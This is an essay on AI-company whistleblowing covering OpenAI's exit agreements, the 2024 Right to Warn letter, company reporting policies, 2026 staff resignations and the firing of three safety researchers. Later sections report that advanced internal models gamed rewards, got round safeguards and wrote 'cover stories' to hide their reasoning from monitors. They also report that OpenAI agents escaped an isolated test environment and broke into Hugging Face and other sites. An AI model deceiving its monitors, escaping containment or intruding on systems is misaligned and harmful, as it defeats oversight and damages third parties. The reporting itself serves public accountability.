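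On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo kept his. CNBC reported that the company also promised to drop non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that "a majority" of past employees were released. On tender offers, OpenAI said only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that it did not expect this to change.

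Kokotajlo probably had no duty to refuse to sign. Signing a lifelong promise of silence makes any later duty to disclose harder to meet, which is a good reason not to sign. But people are not normally obliged to give up 85% of their family's wealth to stay free to give a warning that may never be needed, and those who signed deserve little blame. Their promises also carried little moral weight, much like the agreement Jeffrey Wigand signed to get back his family's health benefits, because OpenAI gave them only pay they had already earned. A signatory who later learned of a grave danger could not reasonably have treated the agreement as a moral reason to keep the danger from the public, although breaking the agreement might have ruined her.

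### Two accounts of Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024, the month Kokotajlo announced his departure, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team. The Information, citing one unnamed person, reported that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear what they had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his own version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he had written an internal memo warning that foreign spies could steal OpenAI's models and its most important methods. Colleagues and some senior staff mostly found it helpful. After a serious security incident at the company a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board pressed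 the executives about security, and HR gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

The alleged leak involved a separate document about the safety and security measures that future AI would need. Aschenbrenner had sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He said this was normal practice at the time and that he had removed anything sensitive first. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI (AI that can do most of what people can) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner answered that the company had already published a similar timetable. He said OpenAI told him it would have given him only a warning over this document if he had not already sent the memo to the board. A company lawyer had also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

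OpenAI did not answer Transformer's questions. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said it shared his commitment to safe AGI but disagreed with how he had described its work.

The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. OpenAI could have fired Aschenbrenner over the document and still have treated him more harshly because of the memo, which is roughly what he says happened. His account could be tested against how OpenAI treated other researchers who sent similar documents to outsiders, but only the company has those records. If he is right about the memo, the case is worrying for anyone who tells employees to raise concerns internally first, because he would have been punished for going to the board, the last internal step in Richard De George's conditions for whistleblowing. He has since published a widely read essay on the future of AI and founded a hedge fund,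 as Fortune (2025) reported, so losing the job did not end his career.

### The letter of 4 June

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI in 2021, helped to organise an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Thirteen people signed it. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

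Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The anonymity fits the signatories' complaint that some of them feared retaliation, though it doesn't show how likely retaliation was. The named signatories seem to have done well since. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, Ziegler and William Saunders work at Anthropic, and Jacob Hilton runs a research organisation. But well-known AI researchers can find other jobs easily, and nobody can trace what happened to the anonymous signatories.

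The letter asked AI companies to commit themselves to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with vested pay.
2. They would set up a way for current and former staff to report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let staff raise such concerns with these bodies or with the public, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
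4. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and, once a company has an adequate anonymous process, should try that first. Until a company has one, they wanted staff to stay free to go to the public. De George expects an employee to exhaust whatever internal channels the firm has, whereas the signatories would expect this only if the firm had built channels that also reach outside it. That seems fairer, since a company could otherwise keep its staff quiet by providing a bad process. But the signatories did not explain who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and an employee who loses an argument may easily think the process has failed. The independent organisation in the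 second principle would be the obvious body to judge, if both sides trusted it.

The signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are not enough "because they focus on illegal activity", while many risks from AI are not yet regulated. They were broadly right. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that a federal law protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Laws for private employees usually cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of legal violations, with New York an exception. These laws sometimes cover an employee who reports a safety problem, for example if her company has misled investors about it. They might not cover a researcher whose company is lawfully releasing a model with weak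 safeguards. Some legislators have since tried to close this gap.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. It cited an anonymous staff hotline, in place since April, and a new safety committee that included board members, but neither gave staff a way to report concerns to an independent organisation.

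### Whether a right to warn implies a duty

A person with a right to do something may choose not to do it. The signatories asked companies to stop punishing people who speak up, but did not claim that keeping quiet is wrong. An employee who thinks her company is slightly careless should be free to say so, but surely has no obligation to.

It is easier to infer a right to warn from a duty to warn than the reverse. If a researcher ought to warn people of a grave danger, she must at least be permitted to, and her company wrongs her by punishing her for it. The signatories' main argument for the right is also a good argument for the duty. They described current and former employees as "among the few people who can hold [AI companies] accountable to the public". If that is true and those few people stay silent, nobody else can give the warning.

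Granting the right to warn would also make the duty to disclose more demanding. Early in 2024, an OpenAI employee could reasonably say that speaking out might cost her most of her savings. If the company adopted the four principles and kept to them, she would lose that excuse, and her silence about a serious danger would be much harder to defend.

The letter listed risks from growing inequality to human extinction, most of which AI companies had already acknowledged, but it described no particular model or failure, so it did not by itself fulfill anyone's duty to disclose. An anonymous signatory at OpenAI who knew that a specific safeguard did not work would still have had a duty to tell someone able to act on it. Saunders went further that September, when he testified to the US Senate that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe.

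### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids agreements that discourage people from reporting to it, and OpenAI's agreements might have broken this rule. One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a formal complaint about this in June 2024 and sent a letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. The Post made the letter public on 13 July.

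The whistleblowers' law firm, KKC, alleged four violations in its press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). It alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. It also alleged that staff had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements broke securities law, and had to give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make the company tell all past and present staff about their right to report.

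OpenAI maintained that it had never tried to stop staff from talking to regulators. On 1 August Senator Charles Grassley asked Altman to say by 15 August how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced (Grassley, 2024). The whistleblowers' lawyer told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but neither the SEC nor OpenAI has announced a result, and AIWI found no public record of any action.

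If the SEC had upheld every point in the complaint, staff would have been safer reporting to the authorities, but the ruling would not have protected someone who told a journalist or an outside evaluator about a lawful but dangerous release.

### The policies that companies published

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. In the three-page document, OpenAI (2024) told staff to report suspected misconduct to a manager, the personnel department, the legal team or the hotline, and promised not to retaliate. The policy covered AI safety concerns that involved a violation of law or company policy. The company would send complaints about "business or policy decisions", including product launches, to the teams responsible for those decisions. The researcher with the failing safeguards has found no violation, so her complaint would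 have gone to the people who had decided to release the model.

A January 2026 revision fixed much of this. OpenAI (2026) now invites reports of any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers or society, for example because of weak safeguards. Staff can take these concerns to the Compliance team, which may pass them to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or may find that the right people have already considered them. OpenAI promises to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. A researcher worried about an upcoming model could therefore still be waiting for an answer when it is released.

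According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a policy Anthropic published in December 2025 concerns breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. That gives staff a clear standard to measure the company against, but a policy limited to such breaches offers less to someone who thinks the rules themselves are too weak. Anthropic, too, had used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. One of its founders said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

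AIWI and more than 35 other signatories have campaigned for every leading developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, and then to publish figures on how staff use it and what happens to their reports. In January 2026 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one company, which he declined to name, responded with a letter from its lawyers demanding that the campaign stop. That demand is odd if the policies are good, because telling people how to complain reveals no trade secrets.

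AIWI judged that OpenAI's revised policy at least partly met 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made, and called it the most comprehensive policy any leading AI developer had published. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies more narrowly, on whether they have said publicly that their agreements do not stop staff from reporting safety problems. In the edition that AIWI dates to January 2026, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0. These grades measure what companies have put in writing, which may differ from how they treat their staff.

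### What OpenAI promised, and who enforces it

OpenAI's two policies can be set beside what the signatories of the June 2024 letter asked for.

| | The letter, June 2024 | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Current and former employees | Officers, employees and outside workers | Anyone working for OpenAI; former employees too where EU law requires it |
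| To whom, inside | The board, anonymously | Managers, personnel, legal team or hotline | Managers and colleagues, Compliance or hotline |
| To whom, outside | Regulators, an independent expert body and the public | Government agencies that enforce the law | Government agencies and Congress |
| On what AI safety subjects | Any concern about risk | Breaches of law or company policy | Any good-faith concern about harm |
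| Who enforces the promise | The company, by its own commitment | OpenAI, except where a law applies | OpenAI, except where a law applies |

Enforcement has changed least. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff without giving a reason, and AIWI warns that an internal policy usually gives them no right enforceable in court. Where no statute applies, an employee who suffers retaliation has to complain to the company she accuses. Under the 2026 policy, the investigator discusses the findings with the personnel department and then with a manager before anyone decides the outcome. Aschenbrenner's case would be no easier to resolve under these rules, because OpenAI would still decide whether it had fired him over the memo or the document.

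Following the usual ethical advice to report concerns inside the company first also carries a legal risk. AIWI cites research in which internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This is partly because most people report internally first, so the figure doesn't show that reporting externally is safer. But the US Supreme Court has ruled that someone who reports only to her employer gets no protection from retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main federal law on financial whistleblowing. An employee may therefore do best to consult a lawyer before raising a concern with her manager.

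OpenAI still largely bars staff from taking concerns to the press. The 2026 policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and a separate announcement (OpenAI, 2026) repeats that current and former staff may not reveal trade secrets except in disclosures the law protects. The policy notes that the law may protect staff in the European Union who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. Those exceptions come close to the signatories' fourth principle, but the policy has no equivalent for American staff.

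The policy also leaves out the independent expert body that the signatories wanted. It lists only public bodies as outside authorities, and it treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to any third party as misconduct unless the law protects the disclosure. A researcher who took her test results to an outside evaluator without permission could therefore lose her job, even though the policy promises to protect employees who raise concerns.

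## Resignations and staff letters at AI companies, 2026

Several researchers resigned from AI companies in 2026 and criticised them in public. One of their posts had well over 100 million views. A duty to disclose covers dangers that people outside the company do not already know about, so reaching a large audience does not mean that someone has met it.

### Sharma and Hitzig in February

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted a resignation letter on X on 9 February saying that "the world is in peril", and not only because of AI. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported him as saying that his team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he did not specify why he was leaving. Tech Brew (2026) reported that he planned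 to become "invisible" and study poetry.

Sharma's remark about pressure in his letter could be a serious charge about safeguards against bioterrorism, one of his worries, or an ordinary complaint about deadlines. If he knew that pressure had weakened a particular safeguard, the letter was too vague to protect anyone, but otherwise he had nothing to disclose and didn't have to say more.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week over advertising in ChatGPT. Her essay in *The New York Times*, which Scripps News quotes, described conversations with ChatGPT as an "archive of human candor", because people tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and careers. She feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to influence users in ways "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". OpenAI had said it would label the ads and that they would not affect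 answers, but Hitzig doubted these promises would last. The company did not respond to Scripps News.

Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported the two departures together, but they were quite different. Hitzig criticised a decision OpenAI had announced, and she gave reasons any reader could assess, as David Parnas did on missile defence. She also wrote that OpenAI "may" already be eroding its principles to increase engagement. An employee who has seen internal evidence of that should describe it as fully as she can without exposing users' data.

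### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support a mechanism that would help to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The National. By September the letter had more than 1,300 signatures, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), or nearly 1,400, according to KEYT.

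A joint letter suits this problem better than a resignation because staff at several companies can ask for something that would slow them all. Signing was also much safer than it had been for the thirteen people who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter, six of them anonymously, because no company could easily fire hundreds of its researchers and the signatories' employers did not oppose the general idea. Anthropic has argued for legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed parts of his proposal, as Asianet Newsable reported.

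The signatories asked for a policy, but their request didn't tell the public about any particular danger. They also asked less of themselves than Paul Berg and his fellow biologists, who in 1974 postponed their own experiments while they waited for rules. Most of the AI staff presumably went on building models. A signatory who knew that a safeguard had failed would still have had a duty to tell someone able to act.

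### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026).

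His argument was more careful than those lines suggest. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding on their own to develop such powerful systems. He told Axios, in an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later.

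He came closest to disclosing something when he wrote that many executives soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A difference between what leaders believe and what they tell the public is worth reporting, as the Exxon case showed. The difference was much smaller here, because AI executives openly acknowledge the danger of their technology, whereas Exxon's executives had cast doubt on climate change. When Anthropic sold shares to the public that autumn, its prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

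Neither company replied at first. Anthropic later told WIRED that it had consistently acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI, eWeek reported.

Two of Coxon's colleagues supported him publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, said in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could nudge them towards better behaviour.

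Hubinger's figure is less unusual than it sounds. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from losing control of AI. But The Next Web rightly warns that such figures are not measurements, and many serious researchers give much lower ones.

Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. This statement is more useful than the 10% figure, which nobody can check, because it concerns work he leads and a legislator could ask Anthropic to show its plan.

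### Chughtai and Robinson

Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, wrote on LinkedIn on 14 September that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that researchers' understanding of how to align AI systems with what people want was "extremely rudimentary". He cited two publicly known developments, AI agents solving difficult mathematical problems and OpenAI agents breaking into the AI company Hugging Face in July. He asked companies to coordinate and end their "manic race". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had taken a broadly similar position the day before by endorsing Amodei's essay on pacing.

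David Robinson probably knew more about OpenAI's safety testing than anyone else who left the company that year and spoke out. In three and a half years there, he helped draft the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

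Robinson called on AI companies to learn from safety experts in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. He also called for new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching them, and wanted it in place before anyone built significantly more capable systems. OpenAI replied that it was working more with external evaluators, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

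Outsiders would most like to hear from Robinson whether those 12 reports were complete. If they were, he had already disclosed a great deal through the official route before he resigned. If any left out a serious danger, he ought to correct that report, and criticising the company's culture would not be enough.

### The unnamed staff in November

On 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who may not all have been employees. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies' most advanced internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, others wanted to stop training new ones, and some thought the problems could be fixed.

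Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests. The sources said that more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting round their safeguards. Developers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, a safety check that developers depend on is failing.

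Employees of several companies also told Mills that their executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point, because the models that carried it out had not been released.

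### What the duty asked of them

The statements can be compared by taking the most specific claim in each and asking what would test it. (Chughtai wrote mostly about the field as a whole.)

| Who | Most specific claim about a company | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Anthropic's safety team faces constant pressure to set aside what matters most | Examples of safeguards that staff weakened or delayed |
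| Hitzig | OpenAI may already be eroding its principles to increase engagement | Internal targets for how much people use ChatGPT |
| Coxon | Executives express more fear privately than in the press | Their answers under oath |
| Hubinger | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | The company's research plans |
| Robinson | OpenAI launches models too fast to take enough care | Records of how long testing lasted before each launch |
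| Mills's sources | Unreleased models hide their reasoning or give cover stories | The test records, or new tests by an outside evaluator |

The duty to disclose applies most clearly to the last row, because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model and the finding is about a serious danger. But the published account omits which models did this, in which tests, and how often. A model that hides its reasoning once in 10,000 runs is a very different problem from one that does so in a third of them. The sources may have withheld these details to avoid being identified, since OpenAI treats leaks to the press as misconduct. Telling a journalist was still better than silence if the companies were not listening, but anyone who has the test results should also try to get them to an evaluator or a regulator, who could make more use of them.

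The duty to disclose did not require the general warnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that Coxon was repeating what others had already said. A researcher who knows nothing beyond what her chief executive has admitted can keep quiet without doing wrong. The warnings still had some value, because readers may suspect that executives exaggerate AI's dangers to make their products sound impressive. A reader who dismisses Amodei for that reason has less reason to dismiss an employee who has just given up his shares. But people will learn much less from the tenth such resignation than from the first.

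Hitzig's and Robinson's essays fall somewhere in between. Both drew on inside experience to criticise decisions that were already partly public. They gave outsiders a better idea of what to ask the company, which is helpful but seems more than the writers had a duty to do.

### Leaving or staying

Robinson said he could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which relays a Business Insider article, reports that he and his colleagues were too busy with current projects to attempt changes that large. He concluded that companies also need outside pressure.

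He gave up a lot of access in exchange. At OpenAI, he worked on the safety findings for each launch before the public saw them. He now knows about 12 past launches but nothing about the next one, and his successor may be less willing to argue. Companies also sometimes dissolve a team after its leader leaves. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after Jan Leike left in 2024, and in February 2026 it disbanded what seems to have been the replacement.

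Employees who stay can lose their jobs for what they say or share, as three OpenAI safety researchers did at about the time Robinson left. They also keep earning equity in the company they are supposed to judge. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had been there for four months, two months before his shares would have begun to vest, and the company was heading for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly.

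The kind of work matters too. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so by resigning he stopped adding to a danger he believed in, much as Joseph Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project. Hubinger's job is to make models safer. By his own estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save about eight million lives on average. He has a very strong reason to stay if his research has that effect, but an equally strong reason to leave if his presence makes a reckless company look responsible and raises the chance of extinction by as much.

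In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport was more shocked by Hubinger's reply than by the resignation. It is strange to hear someone calmly say that his industry may kill everybody, but Hubinger would not have made anyone safer by keeping the estimate to himself. Publishing it did not make his reasons for staying any worse, and it lets people challenge them.

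Coxon and Hubinger were also more effective together than either would have been alone. KEYT describes Coxon as relatively junior and says his post gained attention after Hubinger, who was more senior, confirmed it. Because people still at the company said Coxon was right, it was harder for readers to attribute his resignation to personal disillusionment.

A researcher who knows of a specific danger should usually disclose it before she resigns. An evaluator who repeats her tests will have questions, and the researcher can answer them best while she still has access to the results. If she leaves first, her information will soon be out of date. Resigning first makes more sense if the company is watching her closely or if her own work is making the danger worse.

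### Suspicion of the people who warn

Some critics have questioned the departing staff's motives. Coxon seems to have expected this, since he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Others suspect that staff speak out only once they are rich. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, quotes online commenters on Robinson's essay. One wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. Another said such essays come from people who have made enough money in AI and can now speak freely.

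Disclosing equity is a good idea, and people who stay and reassure the public should do it too. But readers learn only about the speaker's motives from it. Coxon's lost shares suggest that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the end of the decade. Speaking out is also easier for people with money, so we should expect many of those who do it to be wealthy. That would be a reason to protect poorer colleagues, but it wouldn't justify ignoring the wealthy ones.

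Playtech reports another accusation, that some of the resignations are part of a coordinated effort to turn people against AI and bring in government control. The people accused have denied it. Robinson hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the attention, but said the decision to speak was entirely his own. Hiring a firm is a sensible precaution for someone about to criticise a company with a large communications staff, and it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's launches are too fast.

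According to Tom's Hardware, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears a distraction but also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use to train their models, so Huang has at least as much at stake as they do.

The fairest criticism of these statements is that they lack specifics. A Fortune reporter complained that Coxon's post left the public anxious and unsure what to do, and a 凤凰网 writer wanted real evidence that AI has to slow down, rather than more open letters. A specific disclosure would meet both complaints because people could check it and act on it, whereas they can do very little with the news that a researcher is afraid.

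### What changed

Most of the effects are hard to trace. Nolan writes that Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training partly in response to the growing concern, but the models' attacks on other companies were reason enough. Amodei published his essay on pacing within a week of Coxon's post, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said before the post that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, so opinion among AI company leaders was already shifting. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligent AI some time after the July letter, according to The National, but he might have done so without the letter.

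Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, is more optimistic. He argues that staff who object loudly, and sometimes quit, have achieved a lot for the effort involved, because companies fear losing people they need. His example of Anthropic's draft federal AI law gives this some support. The draft would have stopped US states from regulating much of what AI developers do. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic promised to rewrite that part, but Wiblin says it still did not seem willing to let states halt dangerous training. The criticism seems to have won this partial concession, and it concerned a bill that outsiders could read once it had leaked.

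The November report brought calls for Congress to act. Senator Brian Schatz said that waiting until the following year was "absolutely indefensible", and Representative Greg Casar said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Casar's idea has a good precedent in the case of Victor DeNoble, who could describe his nicotine experiments publicly only after a congressional subcommittee pressed Philip Morris to release him from his confidentiality agreement. A committee could do the same for the researchers who spoke to Mills, and ask them which models hid their reasoning and how often.

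## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the most serious known attack by the company's AI agents. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. They deny it, and believe the company punished them for raising safety concerns or for working closely with outsiders. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but anyone at an AI developer who is thinking of talking to an outside evaluator now has to consider these firings.

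### Who disclosed the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.) Hundreds of agents took part. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

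In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, the whistleblower advocate Koch and two co-authors (2026) criticised OpenAI for speaking about the breach only after the victim had. But OpenAI's technical report dates the company's discovery of its part in the breach to 20 July. If that is right, OpenAI disclosed its part within about a day, and its main failure was not noticing for a week what its agents had done.

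The complaint about delay is stronger for the incidents that came to light later, which included intrusions into a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. According to Koch, OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked". An employee who knew that OpenAI had found an intrusion without telling the system's owner would have had a strong duty to press for disclosure, and to go further if the company refused, because the owner can act on such a warning at once and giving it need not reveal any trade secret.

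Much of what the public knows about the scale of the Hugging Face attack comes from METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits. OpenAI let their researchers examine its internal records, and they published a report in late August. OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises reporting by Reuters. The researchers said their main findings survived.

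### A proposal to keep AI reasoning readable

Korbak and Balesni were already known for their work on chain of thought, the written reasoning that developers read to catch a model cheating. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, they led a paper urging developers to keep this reasoning readable. Its co-authors included Wang and senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

By the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction published by Hindustan Times, describes how Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August,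 Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

A joint commitment, like the pause Paul Berg requested in 1974, would keep any one company from falling behind. But nobody can arrange one without talking to people outside their own company.

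Korbak also had to talk to outsiders because he was OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry. He had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR then contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

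Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter asking the US government to help slow AI development. The three researchers credit her with coining "pacing" for this idea, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

Greenblatt was now investigating OpenAI, campaigning to limit how it designed its models, and exchanging private messages with its staff. A company could reasonably want rules for such contacts, even if everyone involved was honest. It isn't clear how precise OpenAI's rules were.

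### The phones and the dismissals

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but said he was worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor.

Within weeks, OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and some other employees, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Signal conversations with him. Some of the researchers had set these messages to delete automatically. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information or to any other reporter.

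A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Koch says this happened two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord of 29 September, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out.

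By the researchers' account, OpenAI explained itself only orally and gave each of them a different reason:

- It told Korbak that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way, through channels it had not approved. He replied publicly that "talking to METR was my job".
- It told Balesni that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property.
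- It told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says that she once needed the access for work, had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove it, and opened one sensitive message by mistake, which she reported immediately.

On 8 October they published a letter to members of OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

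OpenAI answered the next day in a statement that Financial Express quotes at length in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI's research leaders agreed that keeping models monitorable needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and repeated that the company was committed to embedding evaluators. But they said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

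### Where the accounts differ

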